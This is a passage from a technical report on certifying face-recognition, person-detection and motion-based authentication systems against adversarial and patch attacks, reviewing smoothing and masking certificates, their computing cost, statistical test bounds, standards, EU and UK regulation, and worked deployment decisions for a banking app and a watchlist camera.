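A hundred times as much computation therefore only about doubles the certified radius. More noise also increases the radius, as long as the network still recognises the input. To certify changes of up to one grey level in every pixel with p = 0.99, σ would have to be about 0.47, or 119 grey levels. Few face networks would work on such noisy images without special training.

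The 99.9% confidence applies to each decision separately. A phone that checks its user every three seconds makes 28,800 decisions a day, so up to about 29 certificates a day could be based on an overestimate of p. With 1,000 copies, reducing the chance of error to one in a million would fix this and shrink the radius only from 2.46σ to 2.21σ.

Because the method needs only a system's outputs, it can cover a whole authentication system at once. For CNNAuth, the software could add noise to the raw sensor readings and count how often the system accepts, with no need to analyse the Fourier transform or the separate classifier. Sensor data also suit the method better than images. A window of 1,200 values has 64 times fewer values than the face image, so the same radius allows every value to change eight times as much.

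### Averaging embeddings and boxes

Some systems need an embedding or a box rather than a vote. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, averaged the embeddings of the noisy copies. They proved that if the original embeddings have length one, the average never moves more than

L = √(2/π) / σ ≈ 0.80/σ

times as far as the input does. The embedding bound from the previous section then applies to a face matcher that computes its score from the averaged embedding. An average of unit vectors is usually shorter than one, so the operator would have to choose the threshold τ again.

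For a system like Mahmoudifar's, this would take far too much noise. Protecting an average impostor pair against the study's largest budget requires an L of 0.085, and therefore a σ of about 9.4, although the pixel values run only from −1 to 1. Voting on "accept" or "reject" with p = 0.99 would need a σ of only about 1.2, but that much noise would still obscure the face.

Pautov and colleagues tested the method on pictures of birds and everyday objects, not faces. Their system compares each picture with a prototype for each class, the average embedding of a few examples. It failed to reach a decision on 1.2% to 3.8% of pictures, depending on the dataset and settings.

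Their printed formula for the distance to the decision boundary appears to contain an error. It divides by the squared distance between the two nearest prototypes, but should divide by the distance itself. If an embedding lies exactly on one prototype, the boundary is halfway to the other, but the printed formula gives 0.5 however close the prototypes are. For prototypes less than 1 apart, this would make the certified radius too large. An assessor should check which version of the formula the software uses.

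Averaging also fails for bounding boxes, because their coordinates have no fixed limit and a few extreme predictions can move the mean a long way. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats detection as predicting numbers and takes the median of the predictions over the noisy copies. The method works with existing detectors without retraining.

By the argument about the moving cloud, if an attacker changes the image by a length r, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original answers, Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of normally distributed values below z standard deviations. For r = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. Suppose the left edge of a person's box has a median position of 200 pixels, with 194 and 207 at those percentiles. No change of length σ can then move the median outside that range. Likewise, if the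 16th percentile of the detector's confidence is above the detection threshold, such a change cannot hide the person. In practice, the software estimates these percentiles from a sample, so it must also allow for sampling error.

### Smoothing over glasses, age and pose

Noise can also vary the features of a face instead of its pixels. In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) made such changes with StyleGAN, a generative model. They allowed changes in five directions (pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses) and set limits by eye so that the face still looked like the same person.

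The first experiment used projected gradient descent to attack three networks, with 5,000 generated faces in a gallery of 100,000. ArcFace still recognised 84.9% of the faces, while two versions of FaceNet recognised 76.9% and 71.0%. All three were most sensitive to eyeglasses. A larger gallery made the attack easier, and accuracy fell from around 85% with 5,000 identities to around 70% with a million.

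The results depended heavily on the attack. The first attack fooled the network on about 750 of the 5,000 ArcFace faces. The second, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, found one within the limits for only 3 faces. It tried only ten wrong identities per face, which may explain much of the gap.

To compute the certificates, Pérez and colleagues made 10,000 copies of each of 500 faces and changed each copy randomly in the five directions. They describe the certified accuracy within their limits as "remarkably low" and conclude that stronger attacks could fool the networks. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a missing certificate may only mean that the method was too weak to prove anything, and the certificates apply to the smoothed networks, not the original ones.

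*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) adds more noise in directions where similar photographs vary more. For each photograph, the software finds the 500 most similar ones in a collection and measures how they vary. The certified region is an ellipsoid whose half-width in a direction with variance λ is r√λ, where r is the usual smoothing radius. With r = 1, a variance of 4 gives a half-width of 2, and a variance of 0.01 gives 0.1.

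They tested 100 photographs from the CelebA collection on whether the person was smiling:

| σ | Certified accuracy, ordinary noise | Certified accuracy, shaped noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 72% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 92% |
| 1.00 | 45% | 86% |

The 45% figures are not real successes, because under heavy ordinary noise the network always answered "no smile", and a network that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. The comparison also favours shaped noise, because the same σ produces different amounts of noise in the two methods, as Niazi and colleagues acknowledge.

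Two other limits matter more for security. The ellipsoid extends only in the directions found in similar photographs, so adversarial noise will almost always fall outside it. The proof also assumes that the shape of the noise stays fixed at the one computed for the original photograph. A deployed system would receive only the altered photograph, so it would find different neighbours and use different noise. The guarantee therefore applies to a system that already has the original. It may help an assessor study natural variation, but it would not protect a watchlist against an attacker.

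### Covering the patch

Even a small patch can change an image by many times the radius that smoothing certifies. If a 32 × 32 pixel patch changes each colour value by a tenth of the full range, the change has a length of 5.5, compared with the radius of 0.58 in the earlier example. Certificates against patches therefore usually rely on masks.

Suppose a picture measures 224 × 224 pixels and the attacker may place one 32 × 32 patch anywhere. Nine overlapping masks of 96 × 96 pixels can be arranged three by three so that at least one covers the patch completely. Applying that mask to the original and attacked pictures makes them identical, so the network must give the same answer for both, whatever the attacker printed on the patch.

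The defender doesn't know which mask covers the patch. But suppose an assessor has checked that the network labels the original picture correctly under all nine masks. If a patch makes the network mislabel the full picture, the network will still label at least one masked version correctly, and the software can raise an alert when the labels disagree. The assessor's check therefore proves that the system will detect the attack. Recovering the correct label takes more work, because the software has to determine which label is correct.

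### Certificates for person detectors

A detector returns many boxes, so it needs a different way of combining the masked results. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) divides the picture with evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines. For each line, it runs an ordinary detector with one side hidden, then with the other side hidden. It discards boxes that repeat those from the full picture, merges the rest and adds them to the output.

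Any line that does not cross the patch has one side free of it. If someone wears a patch on the chest, a line above it leaves the head and shoulders visible, and a line below it leaves the legs visible. The certificate holds if, for every allowed position of the patch, the detector finds the person in at least one clean part. Using more lines leaves more of the person visible but takes longer to process.

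ObjectSeeker certifies that a box with the right label covers at least a chosen share of the object. This is a weaker requirement than an IoU of 0.5. If a person's box is 200 pixels high, a box of the same width around the top 50 pixels covers a quarter of it, which could be enough for the certificate but gives an IoU of only 0.25. The tracker might then receive a box around the head instead of the whole person.

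Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, certify less. Their system runs an ordinary detector beside a second network that estimates where objects are present. Each feature in the second network sees only a small area, so a patch can corrupt only a few of them. For a patch p pixels wide, features that see r pixels and a spacing of s pixels between them, the number affected in each direction is at most

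(p + r − 1) / s, rounded up.

With p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, that is 6 features per side, or 36 in a square. If the second network finds a group of object-like features where the detector has no box, the system raises an alert. The certificate guarantees that the system will either detect part of the object or raise an alert, so the detector may still draw no box around a hidden person. That can be enough where a guard watches the screen, but an alert doesn't help if nobody reads it.

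Both systems lose little accuracy on unaltered pictures, about 1% for ObjectSeeker and less than 1% for DetectorGuard. DetectorGuard limits its loss by ignoring cases in which the second network misses something that the detector found.

The certificates cover far fewer objects. According to Xiang and colleagues, DetectorGuard certified about 30% of objects in the VOC collection and 10% in COCO, even with a single patch covering 1% of the picture and placed far from the object. ObjectSeeker improved on DetectorGuard by roughly 10 to 40 percentage points. Even if the largest gain applied to VOC, about three objects in ten would remain uncertified. These figures cover all kinds of objects, so an operator would need separate figures for people with the patch on their body.

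Patch size is measured as a share of the whole frame. One per cent of a 1,920 × 1,080 frame is 20,736 pixels, enough to cover a distant person of 100 × 200 pixels completely. A detector can't find a person who is completely covered, so certificates for distant people are possible only for much smaller patches. Clothing patterned from neck to ankle poses the same problem at any distance. Both systems also assume a single patch and address only attacks that hide people, so a patch may still make them detect people who are not there.

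### Newer certificates, so far for image classifiers

The three newest studies, from December 2025 to November 2026, improve patch certificates for networks that assign one label to each image. None tests a person detector or a face matcher.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which guarantees an alert for patch attacks on the pictures it certifies. The simple one-mask rule cannot certify a picture if the network mislabels any masked version, but HiCert can if the network has low confidence in every wrong label. If an attacker adds a patch to such a picture, covering the patch with a mask will produce either a different label or low confidence, and HiCert raises an alert in both cases.

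The drawback is more false alerts. In the ImageNet tests with patches covering 2% of the picture, the network labels 82.5% of the pictures correctly when there is no attack.

| Confidence limit | Correct and certified | False alerts on correctly labelled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One-mask rule only | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% |
| 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% |

With a limit of 1, HiCert would certify everything by raising an alert for every picture. A certified share therefore means little without the false alert rate. If the rates held for a camera recording 25 frames a second, the one-mask rule would raise four false alerts a second, and HiCert with a limit of 0.8 would raise twelve.

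Those results come from a transformer. With ResNet, a convolutional network that is 80.4% accurate, HiCert certified 76.7% of images against a smaller patch of 16 × 16 pixels, while the one-mask rule certified 61.1%.

Earlier masking methods that recover the right label can certify an unaltered picture in the laboratory, but in live use nobody knows whether a picture has already been attacked. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by requiring the label to stay the same under any two masks. If a patch has changed the label, the mask that covers the patch changes the label back, so the picture can't receive a certificate.

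MRCert tests combinations of up to four masks. If adding one mask changes the predicted label, and adding more masks doesn't change it again, MRCert treats that mask as having removed a patch. The table compares MRCert with an earlier method, PatchCURE, on ImageNet. The attacked images come from 500 originals.

| Patch | Method | Unaltered: correct | Unaltered: correct and certified | Attacked: correct | Label changed by attack: recovered and certified |
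|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | 67.6% | 0% |
| 16 × 16 | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 62.4% | 35.1% |
| 32 × 32 | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | 62.2% | 0% |
| 32 × 32 | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 49.0% | 24.8% |

PatchCURE is still better at recovering the right label, but with MRCert the operator knows which answers to trust. A checkpoint could let the certified cases through automatically and send the others to a guard. With the larger patch, about three quarters of the successful attacks would go to the guard. The certificate also holds only if the picture contains at most one patch, and it guarantees only the label that the network would have given the clean picture, which may be wrong.

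The third study returns to formal verification. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, divide a picture into groups of four pixels and let the attacker change k of them, each by a Euclidean length of at most ε. Checking every choice of groups is slow, so they replace the choice with a single condition:

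the lengths of the changes in all groups add up to at most kε.

This allows every attack in the original set and some others, so a proof still holds for the original set. It also removes the yes-or-no choices, which makes the problem much faster to solve. On pictures of 5 × 5 pixels, the problem took 0.08 seconds to solve for the largest network instead of 116, and in a test of a smaller network, the worst score was on average only 0.34% higher than with the slower method.

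On full-size pictures of handwritten digits, the method certified 91 of 100 for a small adversarially trained network, compared with at most 70 for three earlier methods. The earlier methods allow changes across the whole picture, so part of the gain comes from assuming a more limited attacker. On a larger network with ordinary training, two of the earlier methods did better, certifying 84% against 69%. Each proof rules out only one chosen wrong digit.

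The method's "patch" is much weaker than a sticker, which can turn black into white. The 91% result used ε = 0.1, which allows each of the four pixels to change by about 13 grey levels. A 2 × 2-pixel patch that falls across the corners of four groups also needs k = 4. Nakagawa and colleagues tested only fully connected networks and left larger images and modern network designs to future work.

### Can a camera or a phone keep up?

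An assessor can compute certificates for test pictures overnight, but the deployed system has to process the noisy or masked copies live, because the guarantee applies only to a system that uses them. A phone that checks every three seconds has 75 times as long for each decision as a camera that checks 25 frames a second. The table shows how often a network would have to run, assuming 20 lines for ObjectSeeker and nine masks for the classifier methods.

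| Method | Runs per decision | Camera, runs per second | Phone, runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | 2 | 50 | – |
| One-mask rule or HiCert | 10 | 250 | 3 |
| ObjectSeeker | 41 | 1,025 | – |
| MRCert, at most | 256 | 6,400 | 85 |
| Voting over 1,000 copies | 1,000 | 25,000 | 333 |

Measured times suggest that most of these methods are too slow to run on every frame. On a V100, a data-centre graphics card, Pautov and colleagues needed 0.044 seconds per picture with samples of 1,000 copies, 0.51 seconds with 10,000 and 4.7 seconds with 100,000. Even the fastest setting is slightly over the camera's limit of 0.04 seconds, with a network of only four convolutional layers. MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 pictures, or about 2.4 seconds each. At that speed, one camera would need about 60 cards.

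However, a camera system does not have to certify every frame. The police cameras at Oxford Circus captured about 2.3 faces a second on average. If the software smoothed only one good picture of each face, processing 1,000 noisy copies of it at the speed of Pautov and colleagues' small network would occupy a V100 for about a tenth of the time. A real face network would take longer, but might still be fast enough. But the attacker may influence which picture the software chooses, so an assessor would have to test that choice too.

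ObjectSeeker could likewise run once a second, with the ordinary detector on the other 24 frames. That takes 65 detector runs a second instead of 1,025. But a tracker that waits for six detections in a row would ignore a person detected only in the certified frame, so the operator would have to let a single certified detection start a track.

Phones have more time but less computing power. CNNAuth needed about 0.17 seconds per decision in 2018, so only 17 noisy copies would fit into three seconds. Even if all 17 agreed, the certified radius would be 0.43σ at 99.9% confidence. Current phones are much faster and can process many copies together, so a few hundred may be realistic for such a small network. Repeating that work every three seconds would drain the battery, but a developer could save power by smoothing only the checks just before a payment or another sensitive action.

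## Deciding whether the evidence supports deployment

Before approving a system, an assessor has to combine its clean error rates, attack tests and formal verification results into a claim about one particular use. Suppose 1,000 strangers try to get past a phone's motion check. The software accepts 10 of them without an attack. An adaptive attack that may change each sensor reading by up to 1% gets another 140 accepted. Formal verification proves that 600 of the others would be rejected under any such change, and it leaves 250 cases undecided. The best possible attack within the 1% limit would therefore get between 15% and 40% of this sample accepted.

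The assessor should plan for 40%, because any undecided case may hide a working attack. That is about twice what the earlier example phone, which locks after three rejections in a row, can afford. The certificates also put no limit on attacks outside the budget, such as replaying the owner's movements. A useful claim would state all of this:

> In version 4.2, at the threshold customers will use, an attacker who can change each reading by up to 1% can make the phone accept at most 40% of the tested strangers. The phone accepted none of 300 replayed recordings. It rejects 2% of its owner's samples. Nobody has tested poisoned updates.

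### What a finite test can show

If an attack succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If an attack fails 300 times and never succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 1%. One success would raise the bound to 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

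Attempts are often not independent. If 30 people make 10 attempts each, and the attack either always or never works for a given person, the test has only 30 independent results and the bound is 9.5%.

The National Physical Laboratory tested police software and found no false alerts at threshold 63 in 3,988 passes against a watchlist of 180,000 photographs. Scaled to a watchlist of 18,000, the upper bound on the false alert rate is about 1 in 13,300 if every pass is independent. If false alerts depend entirely on who is walking past, the bound rises to about 1 in 1,340, because only 401 people took part. The passes were probably far from independent, since three people caused all seven false alerts at threshold 55.

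The bound also applies only to the attacks tested. Three hundred failed attempts with printed photographs do not bound the success rate of silicone masks, because an attacker does not choose at random from the tester's list.

### What the standards test

Most official tests concern presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a false or altered sample, such as a mask. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023) covers how to test software that detects these attacks and how to report the results. Patterned glasses fit the definition because the wearer shows them to the camera, so a laboratory could include them. The standard does not cover changes to the data after capture or the security of the whole system. NIST's 2023 comparison of face spoof detectors, part 10 of its Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, also covered presentation attacks.

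Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a biometric login may wrongly match at most 1 in 10,000 ordinary impostors in any demographic group. Face systems must detect presentation attacks and should accept fewer than 7% of them. A system with such detection may allow 10 failed attempts in a row before it imposes delays of at least 30 seconds, and must disable the biometric check after 100.

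These limits allow an attacker many attempts. If each spoof has a 7% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 52% after 10 attempts and almost 100% after 100. The 90 attempts after the first 10 would take about 45 minutes. NIST accepts biometrics only in combination with a physical device, but someone who has stolen the phone already has that device.

Manufacturers can also seek certification under an industry scheme, the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). Its smaller test of false acceptance uses 25 people, who form 300 pairs, and its larger test uses 245 people, who form 29,890 pairs. If no errors occur, the 3/n rule gives upper limits on the false acceptance rate of about 1% and 0.01%, which match the two limits in the scheme's table. The rule assumes independent trials, though, and pairs that share a person are not fully independent.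 For two of the four certification levels, the document's text gives a different limit from its table, so a buyer should ask which limit the laboratory applied.

For spoofing, the laboratory tries 14 kinds of attack on 15 people. If a given kind of attack either always works on a person or never does, and it fails on all 15, the upper bound on the share of people it works on is still 18%. The FIDO Alliance itself warns that the false acceptance rate gives no information about dedicated attacks.

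Injection attacks bypass the sensor and feed data straight to the software. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) is a European specification for this threat, and leaves presentation attack testing to the ISO/IEC standard. CEN approved the specification provisionally, for an initial three years. The British edition, BSI's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, lists guidance on detection systems and on planning tests of them. If a tester injects an adversarial example, the product might pass because it detected the injection, which would leave the face matcher untested. FIDO's scheme for remote face checks is less demanding, since it requires only that the manufacturer document its protection against injection and that the laboratory check the document.

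Only ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) deals with proofs. It explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for neural networks, which can cover adversarial examples within a stated set. It leaves the choice of perturbation budget to the user, so a supplier could follow it and still certify robustness only to changes so small that saving the image would erase them.

None of these texts specifies a test for how long an intruder can keep a session open. FIDO's tests end with a single decision to accept or reject, normally within 30 seconds. NIST's limits apply to separate login attempts. Under its guidelines, a front camera's view of a face does not necessarily show that the person meant to authenticate. Operators of continuous systems therefore have to design their own session test.

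### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples, both of which the article names. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later decisions. The article doesn't specify which attacks to test, what budget to give them or what result counts as a pass, so an assessor still has to choose these.

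Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and its entry on biometrics includes remote identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. A watchlist camera performs remote identification. This entry excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so it does not cover login verification and probably does not cover continuous authentication in a banking app. An employer that used the same typing data to monitor its workers' performance could fall under a different entry. A detector that only counts people does not identify anyone, so the biometric entry does not cover it.

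The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including watchlist cameras, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

The Act's separate ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has applied since February 2025, and the delay does not affect it. The ban has exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing serious threats such as terrorist attacks, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority before using an exception.

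### Police facial recognition in the United Kingdom

British rules are looser and more scattered. According to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, forces must follow national police guidance, their own published policies, a code on surveillance cameras, and laws on data protection, human rights, equality and police powers. *Key performance metrics* (College of Policing, 2022), part of that guidance, suggests that false alerts should affect at most 1 in 1,000 passers-by in most situations. It advises forces to measure accuracy on realistic data but lists no measure of resistance to attack. The Home Office has adopted a recommended match threshold of 0.64, but forces can lower it without judicial oversight, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

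The Metropolitan Police's policy allows live facial recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. In April 2026, the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) held that this policy was lawful. The judges considered whether the policy limited officers' discretion enough and refused to admit expert reports on the technology's reach and effectiveness. The ruling is therefore not evidence that the software is accurate or hard to fool. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that an appeal was expected.

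The government now plans a specific law on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent tests for bias and a watchdog whose enforcement action could lead to a court injunction against a police force. It does not mention tests against deliberate evasion. On 17 November, the bill had not yet gone before Parliament, and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner asked in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) who would judge whether each technology works.

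### Fallback checks and human review

NIST requires a non-biometric alternative for every user, because a face or finger sometimes fails to match. A fallback also gives an attacker a second way in. If the biometric check accepts an attacker with probability b and the fallback with probability c, and the two are independent, the total chance is

b + (1 − b)c.

If an attacker has a b = 5% chance of defeating the face matcher and an independent c = 10% chance of defeating the PIN, the chance of unlocking the phone by either route is 14.5%. A perfect face matcher would lower this only to 10%. A phone that asks for a PIN after a failed face check can therefore never be more secure than the PIN.

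When an officer reviews alerts, an alert leads to a stop only if both the software and the officer accept the match. But they may make the same mistakes. In February 2024, police software matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the High Court. Both people and networks can mistake one brother for another, so an assessor should not estimate the rate of wrongful stops by multiplying the software's error rate by the officer's.

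The College of Policing's *Terminology* distinguishes a false alert that an operator dismisses from one that officers discover to be false only after approaching the person. Forces should report the two separately, because only the second involves stopping an innocent person. The EU AI Act normally requires two people to confirm a remote identification before anyone acts on it, but laws can exempt the police.

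### Illustrative decision: a banking app

In a hypothetical banking app, 20 of one million sessions are by thieves with an unlocked phone. Half the thieves behave normally and half use the best attack found in testing. The software flags 95% of the first group and 40% of the second before they can make a payment, and it wrongly flags 2% of owners.

This example uses invented numbers. A successful theft costs £3,000, locking out an owner costs £1 in time and support, and a PIN request costs 5p. One thief in ten knows the PIN. Owners make payments in 300,000 sessions, 15,000 of which include a payment above £500.

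| Policy | Cost of thefts | Cost to owners | Total | Total if the attack always works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further check | £60,000 | £0 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Lock out anyone flagged | £19,500 | £20,000 | £39,500 | £51,500 |
| Ask anyone flagged for the PIN | £23,600 | £1,000 | £24,600 | £35,400 |
| PIN before every payment, no software check | £6,000 | £15,000 | £21,000 | £21,000 |
| PIN if flagged and before payments above £500 | £8,900 | £1,800 | £10,700 | £12,500 |

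The last row assumes that a thief who avoids the flag and doesn't know the PIN takes £500. The policy in that row is the cheapest and depends little on the attack test. Locking people out costs more than requiring a PIN before every payment, even though the software catches two thirds of the thieves.

The bank should therefore deploy the software as an extra check and not rely on it for large payments. It should also consider individual cases that do not show up in averages, such as an owner who cannot pay for a taxi home at night.

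### Illustrative decision: a watchlist camera

For the camera, suppose 50,000 people pass and 20 of them are on a watchlist of 18,000 photographs. Those numbers are invented, but the error rates are the National Physical Laboratory's figures for Corsight's software. The last column compares each threshold with the one above it.

| Threshold | Wanted people found | False alerts | False alerts avoided per extra person missed |
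|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 18.8 | 60 | – |
| 50 | 18.3 | 26 | 81 |
| 55 | 17.9 | 9 | 36 |
| 60 | 17.3 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 63 | 16.6 | None observed | About 3 |

If the police would accept up to 20 false alerts to find one more wanted person, they should set the threshold at 55. Raising it from 50 to 55 avoids 36 false alerts for each additional wanted person missed, but raising it from 55 to 60 avoids only 12. Someone who gives more weight to wrongful stops would choose 60 or 63. The National Physical Laboratory considers false alerts generally the greater concern for the people affected.

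The two lowest thresholds are unacceptable on fairness grounds. At a threshold of 50, the overall false alert rate of 1 in 1,900 meets the police guideline, but the expected rate for Black women is about 1 in 375.

The table leaves out deliberate evasion, which the laboratory did not set out to measure. If 5 of the 20 wanted people wore a disguise that defeated the software on 60% of passes, the number found at threshold 55 would fall from 17.9 to 15.2. That drop is larger than the one caused by raising the threshold from its lowest setting to its highest. These figures would support using the camera to help find people, but not relying on it to keep a determined person out of a building.

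### Logging and retesting

A bank should log the software version, threshold, score, decision and fallback result for each check. Police cannot log every check this way. The Metropolitan Police's system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it does not match, which protects privacy but leaves no record of people it should have matched. The EU AI Act's minimum logging requirements for remote identification also cover input data only for searches that produced a match.

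Operators can measure how often the system misses a listed person by putting staff on a test watchlist and sending them past the cameras, as the College of Policing describes. Some of the staff should wear the disguises used in the attack tests.

Each model update needs new evidence. If an update raises the false rejection rate from 2% to 3%, an assessor needs about 3,800 genuine attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Running both versions on the same recordings usually takes fewer attempts, because the assessor can concentrate on the decisions that changed.

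Old adversarial examples are useful for a quick check of a new version of the model, but they may not transfer to it, so the assessor has to compute new attacks and certificates. A new camera, a new threshold or a much longer watchlist also requires a retest. For systems that adapt to their users, NIST requires a limit on how long the adaptation may continue, and the assessor should retest when that period ends.
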